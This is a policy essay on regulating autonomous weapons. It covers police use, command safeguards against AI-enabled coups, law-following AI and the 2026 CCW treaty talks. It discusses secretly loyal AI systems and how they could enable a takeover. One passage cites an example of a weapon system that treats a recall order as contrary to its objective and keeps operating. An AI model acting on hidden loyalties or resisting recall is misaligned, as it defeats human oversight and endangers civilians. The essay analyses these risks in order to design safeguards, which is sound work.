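The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows how a prohibition can cover warfare but not policing. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, stockpile or use chemical weapons, but the definition excludes chemicals intended for permitted purposes, including "law enforcement including domestic riot control". A separate clause forbids the use of riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, but police may still use them on a crowd.

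The usual reason for banning tear gas in war but allowing police to use it is that soldiers under attack cannot easily tell it from nerve gas and might retaliate with something worse. That is a sensible reason to keep tear gas out of war, but it does not protect demonstrators. Similarly, states banned expanding bullets in war in 1899, but many police forces use them because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another.

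A law-enforcement exemption can also cover more than its drafters expected. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding an audience hostage, and more than 120 hostages died. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not decide until 2021 that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the convention's law-enforcement exemption.

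A treaty that banned autonomous weapons against people only in armed conflict would leave a gap even if it had no exemption for domestic use. An interior ministry could buy the machines that the army had to give up, and the factories could stay open. Heyns noted that most weapons that are illegal in war are also illegal in policing, so police use might still be prohibited. But weapons lawyers would have to argue for that prohibition under general human rights law.

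The label "less lethal" might make domestic use easier to defend. Common Dreams' *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (2014) quotes Heyns's warning that officials may rely on this label and not check whether they are using more force than they need. Some of this equipment already involves automation. The Intercept's *Specter of Drones Firing Tear Gas on Crowds Worries Human Rights Group* (2015) lists a tear-gas machine that a suspected robbery can trigger and an American machine that releases gas to herd prisoners. The first might count as an autonomous weapon under the GGE's draft definition, which includes systems that injure without killing.

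### Armed drones during a disputed election

Suppose a president claims to have won an election by 20,000 votes and the opposition accuses him of fraud. His interior ministry sends 200 armed drones to patrol the capital, with software that selects people who appear violent. For a week the drones only fly and film. Then 30,000 people march to the electoral commission and block the street, and the drones disperse them with tear gas. The next day the drones shoot four people dead, one of whom was about to throw a petrol bomb into an occupied bus.

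The laws of war do not apply when a president uses autonomous weapons against the state's own population and is not fighting an organised armed group. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) with the usual scope would not apply either.

Now suppose two army battalions join the opposition and fight government forces for control of part of the city for a month. This is probably an armed conflict, so the laws of war protect civilians caught in the fighting. They also let the president's forces attack the mutineers as enemy fighters without waiting for each of them to pose an imminent threat. The police rules would still apply to a march elsewhere in the city.

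Human rights law applies from the first day. According to Kiai and Heyns, filming a peaceful crowd in a way that intimidates it can violate the right of assembly. Blocking the street does not make the march violent. Police may disperse a peaceful march that causes serious and sustained disruption, but only as a last resort and with minimal force, so gassing the marchers at once would probably be unlawful. Three of the killings are plainly unlawful. A human officer might have been justified in shooting the person with the petrol bomb, but under the Human Rights Committee's interpretation, no fully autonomous weapon should have been deployed there.

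The president has therefore broken the law several times in two weeks. His opponents can go to court, but the same judges may have to decide who won the election, and the drones are outside their courthouse. Some countries allow complaints to the Human Rights Committee, but these usually take years, and the committee cannot enforce its conclusions.

Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty that would apply in peacetime as well as war and would ban developing, producing and using autonomous weapons that target people. Under this treaty, the president would have been in breach before the election. Other governments could object when the ministry tested or built the drones, while the courts and the opposition could still act, instead of waiting for a legal judgment after the shooting. If the treaty also banned transfers, foreign companies in member states could not sell him the drones.

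The patrol would comply with the ban if loyal operators approved every shot, and so would a siege of parliament. The treaty also would not prevent the president from ordering the patrol on his own authority while his re-election was in dispute.

### Police robots in 2026

Armed police robots already exist, although those in the best-known cases did not choose their own targets. In July 2016, Dallas police sent a robot carrying explosives into a garage and detonated them, killing a gunman who had shot several officers. *Autonomous Platforms in U.S. Law Enforcement* (2018) describes this as the start of a new age in the use of lethal force by American police.

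American rules are patchy. North Dakota prohibited lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but not less lethal ones. In 2022 San Francisco became the first city to ban its police from using robots for deadly force, according to the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The EFF considers that ban too narrow and wants rules that cover drones as well as ground robots, and that prohibit deadly force, pepper spray, rubber bullets, tasers and deliberate collisions. It also wants cities and states to stop buying armed machines.

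The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thinks that whether American police arm their drones depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on law, and that those commitments can change. Axon, a large police supplier, paused work on taser-armed drones for schools after a public outcry. But another company, Campus Guardian Angel, planned trials in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026, with drones designed to crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him. The head of Skydio, which supplies many police forces, has said the company was wrong to suggest that it would stop the military from arming its drones. EFF infers from this that police drones could be armed too.

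A ban on bodily harm by any police robot would cover autonomous ones without requiring a definition of autonomy. It would also cover remotely operated machines, which the proposed treaty largely does not regulate. However, city rules bind only city police, and a national government trying to stay in power could send in its own forces. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns urged states to align their national laws on police use of force with international standards. In his 2014 talk, he suggested that police weapons might also need a legal review before use, like the one the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons of war.

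### Objections to covering policing

A government that wants to keep policing out of a treaty on autonomous weapons can argue that how it keeps order is a matter of sovereignty. Article 1(4) of the CCW seems to support this argument, but it protects only "legitimate means". One party has also declared that it interprets this part of the article in line with the UN Charter and other international rules, according to Verdragenbank. States that joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights have already accepted international limits on police use of force, and a treaty clause would make those limits more specific for autonomous weapons.

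A stronger objection concerns the CCW's remit. The convention's diplomats and military lawyers work mainly on armed conflict, and a dispute over policing could delay rules for wars in which people are already dying. Amnesty International's *Autonomous weapons systems in law enforcement*, a submission to the UN secretary-general, notes that the debate has concentrated on military use. Paragraph 7 answers the legal part of the objection, but the delay would still be a problem. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) argues for taking the subject to the General Assembly, where states could pay more attention to human rights law. Chengeta and Manyatera (2026), in *Examining the jus ad bellum*, also want comprehensive governance that connects the laws of war with human rights law.

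The most practical objection to covering policing is that it would lose votes. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. Some of these states suppress protests and may much prefer a treaty that restrains foreign armies to one that restrains their own police. In the CCW, a single state's opposition can block agreement. However, the secretary-general's 2024 report on autonomous weapons included the view that police use raises specific concerns, according to Stop Killer Robots, so the subject would not be new.

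In 2024, Morris Tidball-Binz, a later special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. He also called for states to pledge voluntarily not to use autonomous weapons domestically, which they could do without waiting for a treaty. But a ruler who planned to use the weapons against his opponents could refuse to make the pledge or break it.

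Another compromise, less far-reaching than Human Rights Watch's proposal, would ban autonomous weapons that target people "under any circumstances", a phrase already used in the chemical and landmine treaties. The detailed controls on other autonomous weapons would apply only in armed conflict. Governments that want weapons that target people for their police would still refuse to join. That may be worth accepting, because a treaty that let a state keep these weapons for its police would also leave them available to its army.

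## Rules on who may command autonomous forces

A treaty against power concentration would have to regulate who gives orders to autonomous weapons as well as what the weapons may attack. The fullest list of possible rules is in the report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson and colleagues, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. They address AI developers and governments, and do not propose turning the rules into international obligations. They are also unsure which rules would work best. Their analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies, although they think many of the principles apply more widely. A treaty would also have to bind states whose constitutions already give one person control of the army.

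| Rule | What it would require | Route to power it mainly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per commander | Nobody directs more than a set number of armed systems | Machines openly loyal to one leader |
| Junior officers in charge of small groups | Orders to a large force pass through many officers | Machines openly loyal to one leader |
| Multi-person authorisation | An order takes effect only when several people approve it, with more approvals for larger operations | Machines openly loyal to one leader; stolen passwords |
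| Court veto | Judges can stop an unlawful order | Machines openly loyal to one leader |
| Several suppliers | No single company or AI developer stands behind all the systems | Secret loyalties |
| Off-switches | People can shut systems down by a mechanism that does not depend on the AI | Secret loyalties; hacking |
| No private or personal forces | Only state forces under independent oversight hold armed systems | Secret build-up |
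| Bans and caps on classes of weapon | No state has a certain type of weapon, or more than a set number | All four, in part |
| Law-following AI | Systems refuse unlawful orders, whoever gives them | Machines openly loyal to one leader |

Davidson and colleagues propose most of these measures in some form. For private forces, they ask for government oversight of weapons development, which is weaker than a ban. The proposed bans on classes of weapon come from campaigners and from the debate about small anti-personnel drones.

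### Limits on what one person can direct

A cap on how many autonomous weapons one person may direct needs a definition of "direct". A workable definition might be that a person directs a weapon if their order reaches it without needing the agreement of anyone else who is entitled to refuse. Under this definition, a general who can launch 10,000 drones from his own screen would be directing them, while a general who orders 200 captains to attack would not be directing their drones if each captain can refuse.

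One way to apply the cap is to keep the existing chain of command and put junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons. Senior officers could then command large numbers of weapons only through their subordinates, as Davidson and colleagues suggest. This would restore some of the dependence on other people that automation removes.

A limit on how many drones one officer may command is hard to set. If the limit were 50, a fleet of 100,000 drones would need 2,000 officers. But surrounding a parliament with 300 drones would take only six officers, and a president could probably find six loyal ones among 2,000. With a limit of five, the president would need 60 loyal officers, but the whole fleet would need 20,000, and a country that bought drones because it was short of soldiers would lose much of the benefit. A treaty could set a low limit near the capital and a higher one at the front,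 though long-range drones could threaten the capital from far away.

Splitting command also makes a force less effective in combat. Twenty officers would have to share command of a swarm of 1,000 drones that works best as a unit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that autonomous systems may operate without communications or faster than a commander can intervene. The junior officer may therefore be in charge only until launch.

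A junior officer is not much of a check if he approves whatever appears on his screen. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of the US Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She was talking about mistaken targets, but the same applies to an unlawful mission, because an officer who sees only a list of coordinates may not realise that they surround the supreme court.

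The United States is moving towards a more central organisation of its autonomous forces. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that a Pentagon memo published on 3 December 2026 set milestones for establishing a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027. Support in Congress is uncertain. A single command would not by itself let its commander direct every machine, because the commander would still give orders to subordinates. But the design of the command software would matter more, because it would determine whether subordinates could stop an order or only see a copy of it.

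### Several approvals for large operations

Davidson and colleagues also suggest letting a large force act as one group but requiring several people to approve its orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective. American nuclear forces use a weaker version of this, in which two officers must act together to launch a missile, so one rogue officer can't launch it alone. But the president alone can order the launch, and the officers only confirm that the order is authentic. To restrain a head of state, approvers would also have to judge whether the order should be carried out.

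Suppose each officer independently refuses an unlawful order with probability 0.3. The chance that all *n* officers approve it is 0.7 to the power *n*, which is about 17 per cent for five officers and 3 per cent for ten. But if each officer also independently fails to approve a lawful order 2 per cent of the time, because of a lost connection or a mistake, requiring unanimity blocks about 10 per cent of lawful orders with five officers and 18 per cent with ten.

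| Approvals required | Unlawful orders that succeed | Lawful orders that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 90% |
| 10 of 10 | 3% | 82% |
| 9 of 10 | 15% | 98% |
| 7 of 10 | 65% | over 99.9% |

A nine-out-of-ten threshold obstructs the army less often than a five-out-of-five threshold and lets through fewer unlawful orders. A seven-out-of-ten threshold hardly ever obstructs the army, but it lets through most unlawful orders.

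All of this assumes that the officers decide independently, and a president who appoints them can destroy that independence. If the figure of 0.3 means that 30 per cent of officers would refuse an unlawful order and the other 70 per cent would approve anything the president wanted, ten officers drawn by lot would all be loyalists about 3 per cent of the time. If the president knows who the loyalists are and picks ten of them, they will approve every order. Even if each pick has a one in 20 chance of being wrong, doubling the number of signatures from five to ten achieves little, because it only lowers the chance that all of them approve from 77 to 60 per cent.

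Officers may also influence one another. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers facing a coup mainly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. One tactic is to assemble the senior commanders, announce that they all support the coup, and count on nobody objecting.

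Suppose this works half the time, reducing each officer's probability of refusing to 0.05, and that the probability is 0.55 the other half. The average is still 0.3, but all ten officers now approve 30 per cent of the time, ten times as often as when they decide independently.

It would help if parliament appointed some of the approvers and an independent body drew others by lot from a pool of trained officers. Each could also answer without knowing what the others had decided. The rule would have to stop the commander from replacing anyone who refused. If he may ask up to 15 officers until he has ten approvals, the chance that an unlawful order succeeds rises from 3 per cent to 72 per cent. Cryptography can enforce the threshold by splitting a key among ten holders so that at least nine are needed to unlock the weapons. However, engineers could remove that protection by installing new software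 if someone ordered them to.

The main military drawback of having several officers review an order is delay. If ten officers each take ten minutes, an enemy drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour covers 25 kilometres while they review the order simultaneously, or 250 if they review it one after another. Armies would therefore need exemptions for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and drones, and advance approval for some defensive plans.

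Davidson and colleagues mention another possible safeguard, a court veto over unlawful orders. Judges do not depend on generals for promotion, but no court could examine thousands of combat orders a day. A veto would be more practical for rare orders, such as sending armed machines into the country's own cities. American surveillance law offers a model for emergencies. The attorney general can authorise urgent surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. In a coup, seven days would be far too long. A court may also hear only the government's version of events, and a ruler can appoint its judges over time.

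Approval and review requirements do little if governments treat them as advice. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six principles for responsible AI. Congress's auditors later surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. But an approval rule that existed only as guidance would face the same problems.

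### Several suppliers and an off-switch

Davidson and colleagues want armies to use several providers to guard against secret loyalties. They add that the providers must not all rely on the same developer's AI to design and pilot their machines, since that developer could then subvert every machine.

Dividing the contracts equally among suppliers may not be enough to prevent a coup. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a coup might succeed with only 10 per cent of the systems secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. Three equal suppliers would each provide a third of the systems, more than three times that share. Some of the remaining force must therefore be able to resist, so it needs lawful commanders who can use it quickly.

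Davidson also suggests putting two developers' AI in each robot, with one system controlling it and the other able to shut it down. If each system had an independent 5 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty, there would be a 0.25 per cent chance that both did, and the safeguard would fail only if both were loyal to the same person. The second system would add weight and cost to a small drone, and a fault in either system could disable the drone. None of this would restrain a president who openly commands every supplier's machines.

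An off-switch is a last resort if the machines have a hidden aim or a hacker takes them over. Davidson and colleagues want it to be remote, under human control and hard-coded, so that it does not depend on a neural network interpreting an order correctly. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives an example of the risk without one. Commanders recall a unit because tensions have eased, but the system has been told to "defend at all costs", treats the recall as contrary to its objective and continues. A simple circuit that cuts power to the weapon would work regardless of the software's output.

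A remote shutdown switch needs a radio link, which some drones lack. A timer could instead disarm a weapon unless somebody renewed its authorisation every few hours. An enemy could exploit either method by imitating the shutdown signal or jamming the renewal.

It also matters who controls the shutdown switch. A president with sole control could shut down the units that might defend parliament and leave his own running. If any one of ten people could shut down the whole force, a single traitor could disarm the country during an invasion. It might be safer to let each person stop part of the force and require several of them to stop all of it.

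### Private forces and whole classes of weapon

A ban on private forces would prohibit companies, political parties and individuals from owning armed autonomous systems. A ban on personal forces would prevent a head of state from keeping such systems outside the regular army and its oversight. These bans would do little to weaken states militarily, because states would keep their armies.

The main weakness of bans on private armies is enforcement. The Philippine constitution of 1987 calls for dismantling private armies, yet a powerful family's militia killed more than 50 people in Maguindanao in 2009. Rulers can also give a personal force official status. Russia's National Guard is a state body, but it has answered directly to the president since 2016. A useful ban would have to be based on who commands a force, whatever its legal name.

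Rules on who may command autonomous forces would also have to cover the means of building them. Davidson and colleagues argue that companies should research weapons that could enable a coup only under government supervision, and that both the legislature and the executive should oversee the government's own projects. They think oversight should depend on what a factory could make, because a plant that produces delivery drones might switch quickly and discreetly to armed ones. Inspectors would therefore have to visit many civilian factories, and the owners would object to the expense and the risk to trade secrets.

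Bans and caps on classes of weapon limit what anyone can command, so they do not depend on officers having the courage to refuse orders. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would remove the machines most useful against a crowd. Caps are harder to apply to drones. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited tanks and artillery, which last for decades, but armies use up cheap drones by the thousand every month. A limit of 2,000 would leave most armies at war short of drones, and would still allow a ruler more than six times the 300 needed for the siege of parliament. Caps are probably better suited to limiting one state's power over another.

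### Law-following AI

The remaining rule would apply to the machines themselves. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law. They use "agents" to mean systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, which could include operating military drones. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

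O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get their principal into trouble. Fear of prison may deter a human official from committing a crime for a president, but a machine has no such fear, so punishment after the event would deter it less. They regard officials' imperfect loyalty as an important safeguard against tyranny, and want the law to exclude AI agents from sensitive government work unless the agents demonstrably follow the law.

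Software has become much better at reading law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025. But an exam supplies the facts, and a ruler could give a machine false ones. A cheap drone also cannot carry the hardware for a large language model, so the legal check would probably take place at a command centre, and a ruler who controlled the centre could bypass it.

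A duty to follow national law also gives people little protection when the law itself concentrates power. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes how Venezuela's leaders turned a democracy into an authoritarian state by gradually filling the courts and legislature with loyalists and changing the laws. A machine that followed each new law would have helped them. In a country whose constitution gives one man total power, it would obey him. A treaty would therefore need its own list of forbidden acts.

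### Should a weapon be able to refuse?

A machine that always obeys gives its commander a more dependable force than any human army. Allowing machines to refuse orders would limit the commander's power, but it would also take part of the decision away from people, which the campaign for meaningful human control is trying to prevent. Most rule-makers have so far favoured obedience.

In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require autonomous systems to allow human supervision, intervention or termination, and manual control in an emergency, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The systems would have to comply with the law, but the requirements do not include a duty to refuse an order. The bill stalled in July when a vote to move towards debate failed, as Mondaq's *Senate NDAA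 Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* reports.

Part of the conflict disappears if machines may refuse orders to attack but must always obey orders to stop. Human control exists mainly to prevent unintended force, and a drone that stays on the ground does not cause that harm. But inaction can also be dangerous. Soldiers may die if a drone refuses to defend them, and a plotter with a small loyal force benefits if all the other machines stand idle. He could also order those machines to stop, since they must obey. Halting a large part of the force would therefore need approval from several people too.

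People could also be allowed to overrule the refusal. According to *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a machine that can deliberately refuse needs a command structure through which the user can override its objection. Its example is a robot guide dog that stays put when its blind owner tells it to cross, because it has detected a car running a red light that the owner doesn't know about. With a military order, the officer may be the one who knows more, including facts that justify an apparently unlawful attack.

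An autonomous weapon's refusal of an order restrains the commander only if someone else must agree to override it. A refusal could therefore trigger multi-person authorisation: the machine waits, records its reason and sends the order to officers outside the commander's control, so that people still make the decision but no one makes it alone. Milder responses could come first. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes systems that ask for clarification or propose another plan before they override a command. If a drone asked a colonel to confirm that his target was the national assembly, this would at least prevent him from later claiming that he had made a mistake.

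False alarms are a serious problem for this compromise. Suppose an army issues 100,000 orders in a war, of which ten are part of an attempt to seize power. If the software refuses 95 per cent of those ten and 1 per cent of the rest, it produces about 1,000 mistaken refusals and nine or ten correct ones. Officers would soon learn to override it without reading the reason. An enemy might also provoke refusals, for instance by painting hospital markings on its lorries. Both problems would be smaller if the duty to refuse covered only a few rare kinds of order.

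### Refusing only domestic or unconstitutional orders

Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Armies could use them abroad, and at home only against foreign invaders or other AI systems. Only human soldiers would deal with a domestic uprising. The weapons would not have to interpret a constitution, and a ruler who wanted to use force against a crowd would still need human soldiers, who might refuse to shoot.

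Even this simple rule needs definitions that a leader might manipulate. Russia claims several Ukrainian provinces as its own and China claims Taiwan, so a rule based on territory would depend on which borders the engineers used. Ukraine is fighting a foreign army on its own soil, so it would rely heavily on the exception for invaders. But that exception would be hard to apply to soldiers without insignia, like those who seized Crimea in 2014, and a president could abuse it by calling protesters foreign agents. The rule also covers only firing, so it would not prevent a siege.

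Exceptions can weaken such a rule. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of federal troops to enforce the law at home, but the Insurrection Act makes exceptions, and the president largely decides when they apply.

A duty to refuse unconstitutional orders would address the danger more precisely, but someone has to decide what the constitution means. In the United States, lawyers who work for the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring machines to reject some of those interpretations would intrude on the president's authority. If the machines had to accept them, the duty would still restrain others but not the president, whose lawyers could declare an order constitutional.

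O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a machine left to make the judgement itself might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the machine to predict how a court would rule, although some rules that bind a government are unlikely ever to reach a court. The prediction would also have to ignore the possibility of somebody bribing or intimidating the judges. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that machines could predict how Supreme Court judges acting in good faith would rule. Without that condition, judges who joined a coup could lead the machines to support it.

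Courts could also acquire too much power. If one judge's ruling changed how every machine behaved, whoever influenced that judge would influence the whole army. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Some disputes may have no good legal answer. The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal separation from Britain. Davidson agreed that this was a difficulty. If California declared independence illegally but with wide support across the country, the designers of an automated army would already have decided how it would respond.

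### Two sample clauses

These clauses are illustrations. No government or organisation has proposed them, and the numbers are invented. "Directs" has the meaning defined above.

> *Sample clause A (illustration).* (1) No person may direct more than 50 autonomous weapon systems. (2) An operation that uses more than 500 such systems requires the approval of nine of ten designated officers, four of whom the legislature appoints. (3) No one may replace a designated officer for refusing approval. (4) The designated officers may approve a defensive plan in advance, for a stated area and for no more than 30 days.

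> *Sample clause B (illustration).* (1) No state may use autonomous weapon systems to attack, surround or occupy its own legislature, courts or electoral authorities, or to use force against anyone in its territory except the armed forces of another state. (2) Each state shall design its systems not to carry out an order to do any of this, and to report the order to the legislature and the highest court. (3) Nothing in this clause allows a system to disregard an order to stop.

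Suppose an enemy sends 400 armoured vehicles across the border at night and cuts the main communications network. Under clause A, ten officers with 50 drones each can respond immediately. A larger operation needs nine approvals, which may be impossible to obtain without communications. If the designated officers have recently approved a plan, thousands of drones can launch within the area it covers. If the invaders break through to a city outside that area, commanders need new approvals or must fight with no more than 500 drones. The advance approval is the easiest part of the clause to abuse. A government that kept tensions high could have the plan renewed every month until the officers approved it without reading it.

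Clause B lets the drones fight the invaders on home soil. But if enemy troops occupied the parliament building, autonomous weapons could not attack it, so soldiers or remotely piloted drones would have to retake it. The system might also fail to fire at enemy soldiers without insignia.

Suppose parliament votes to remove the president for corruption. He claims that too few members were present, the speaker declares herself acting president, and both send orders to the army. For a large operation, the president would need at least three of the four officers whom the legislature appointed, and the speaker would need at least five of the other six. Neither is likely to get that many. But Clause A's numbers suit a war and do not prevent a small coup. With six loyal officers, the president can surround parliament with 300 drones, because that is below the threshold of 500.

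Clause B prevents the siege without anyone having to establish who the lawful president is. But the drones could still hover over a television station or the barracks of a regiment loyal to parliament if they used no force. Adding those places to the list would help, but might also prevent the army from using drones to guard them against saboteurs. The president could also order every other unit's machines to stop, an order clause B requires them to obey, and then send human guards into the chamber.

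Remotely piloted drones fall outside both clauses, so the president could still carry out the siege with 30 loyal operators. To prevent that, negotiators would have to extend clause B to all armed drones, and the treaty would then cover more than autonomous weapons.

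## Where such rules could be agreed

Many governments would want the main military powers to take part in negotiating clauses like these. The forums that deal with autonomous weapons differ in who their members are, how they make decisions, and whether they can address issues beyond the conduct of war.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Legal force | Room for rules on command and domestic use |
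|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel | Consensus | A protocol binds the states that join it, but the text due in 2028 may bind nobody | Some on command in war; policing only if every party agrees |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Vote | Resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can convene a treaty conference | Both |
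| Separate treaty | States that choose to attend | Organisers set the rule, often a two-thirds vote | Binds the states that join | Both |
| US-led declaration and military AI summits | States that endorse each text | Each state decides for itself | None | Some on command; little on policing |
| US–China talks | Two states | Both must agree | None so far | Both, in principle |

### The CCW's Seventh Review Conference

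The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years. The seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and had to decide what the GGE would do next, because the group's three-year mandate was ending. Procedural disputes had already damaged the convention's work. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

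Governments came to the conference with very different plans. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) compared their working papers with the final document.

| Plan | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
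| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations, without holding another round of discussion first. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, the designated chair of the committee that would handle the question, published the slower plan on 23 October.

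The United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the American timetable and told The Guardian that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The talks that produced the ban on cluster munitions took about that long.

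Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia held up the conference on its opening day in a dispute over observers' rights. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of states that are not parties.

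*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold published it in his newsletter, which belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He reports that early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around all of its operative parts. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, and few delegates seemed to know what that meant.

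Overnight, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. The protocol became an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and omitted "prohibitions and restrictions".

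Press accounts differ on who was to blame. According to Antena 3's summary of the Guardian's report, Russia led the opposition, and diplomats told the newspaper that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a compromise. Løvold blames both countries, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters only that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The final document doesn't name the objectors or give their reasons. It is fairly clear that the United States stated its opposition to a binding text in writing before the conference began, and that Russia held out longest against the wording.

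The result is still a small advance on the previous mandate, which required the GGE to "consider and formulate" a set of elements (United Nations, 2025). The group must now write the instrument itself and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", as Anews reported. But the GGE also works by consensus, so any party can block that recommendation in 2028. Even if every party agreed to a protocol, each could decline to join it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers.

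### Positions of the main states

Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough if states apply it faithfully. Its delegates in Geneva reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert recalls a 2023 debate in which a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations gave priority to human control and said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". Israel also considers existing humanitarian law sufficient, according to Dias (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper article *ONU prepara regras para controlar desenvolvimento de 'robôs assassinos' até 2028*.

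China's position is less clear. Antena 3 lists it with Iran among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, but three weeks earlier it had abstained when a UN committee called for negotiations. Hiebert calls its position deliberately ambiguous. Beijing has supported some kind of ban on and off, while its army tries to automate nearly every part of warfare.

Reports of European governments' positions conflict. Antena 3 says that European and NATO members supported a protocol or were open to one, but it also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. In a working paper published by the United Nations (2025), 44 signatories, including France and Germany, declared themselves ready to negotiate "an instrument". Since an instrument need not be binding, a government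 could sign that paper and still argue against a treaty. Some governments may also prefer a non-binding text but accept a protocol if others insist.

Support for a binding text was wide but fell well short of consensus. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favor (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

### Why regulation is difficult

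In *Stepping back from the brink*, the political scientist Frank Sauer (2021) explains why autonomous weapons are harder to regulate than earlier weapons. He favours regulation and belongs to one of the groups that founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so he has no motive to exaggerate the obstacles.

Agreement is difficult partly because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and nobody can tell from the outside how much a given weapon depends on people. The treaties that limited nuclear missiles and tanks worked by defining objects and counting them. For autonomous weapons, states have to agree on which tasks people must perform, and the answer varies with the situation. Sauer thinks a warship's automatic missile defence may be under adequate control on the open sea, while a tank's gun in a city would need a person to trigger every shot.

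The other difficulty is that autonomy has wide military value. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon, and armies could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons. Autonomy could benefit a whole army because autonomous weapons could react faster, work without a radio link and need fewer personnel, with one person operating dozens or hundreds at once. India hopes autonomy will help it catch up with richer militaries. Relations between the great powers were also poor when Sauer wrote, and he feared that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia might soon lapse, as it did in February 2026.

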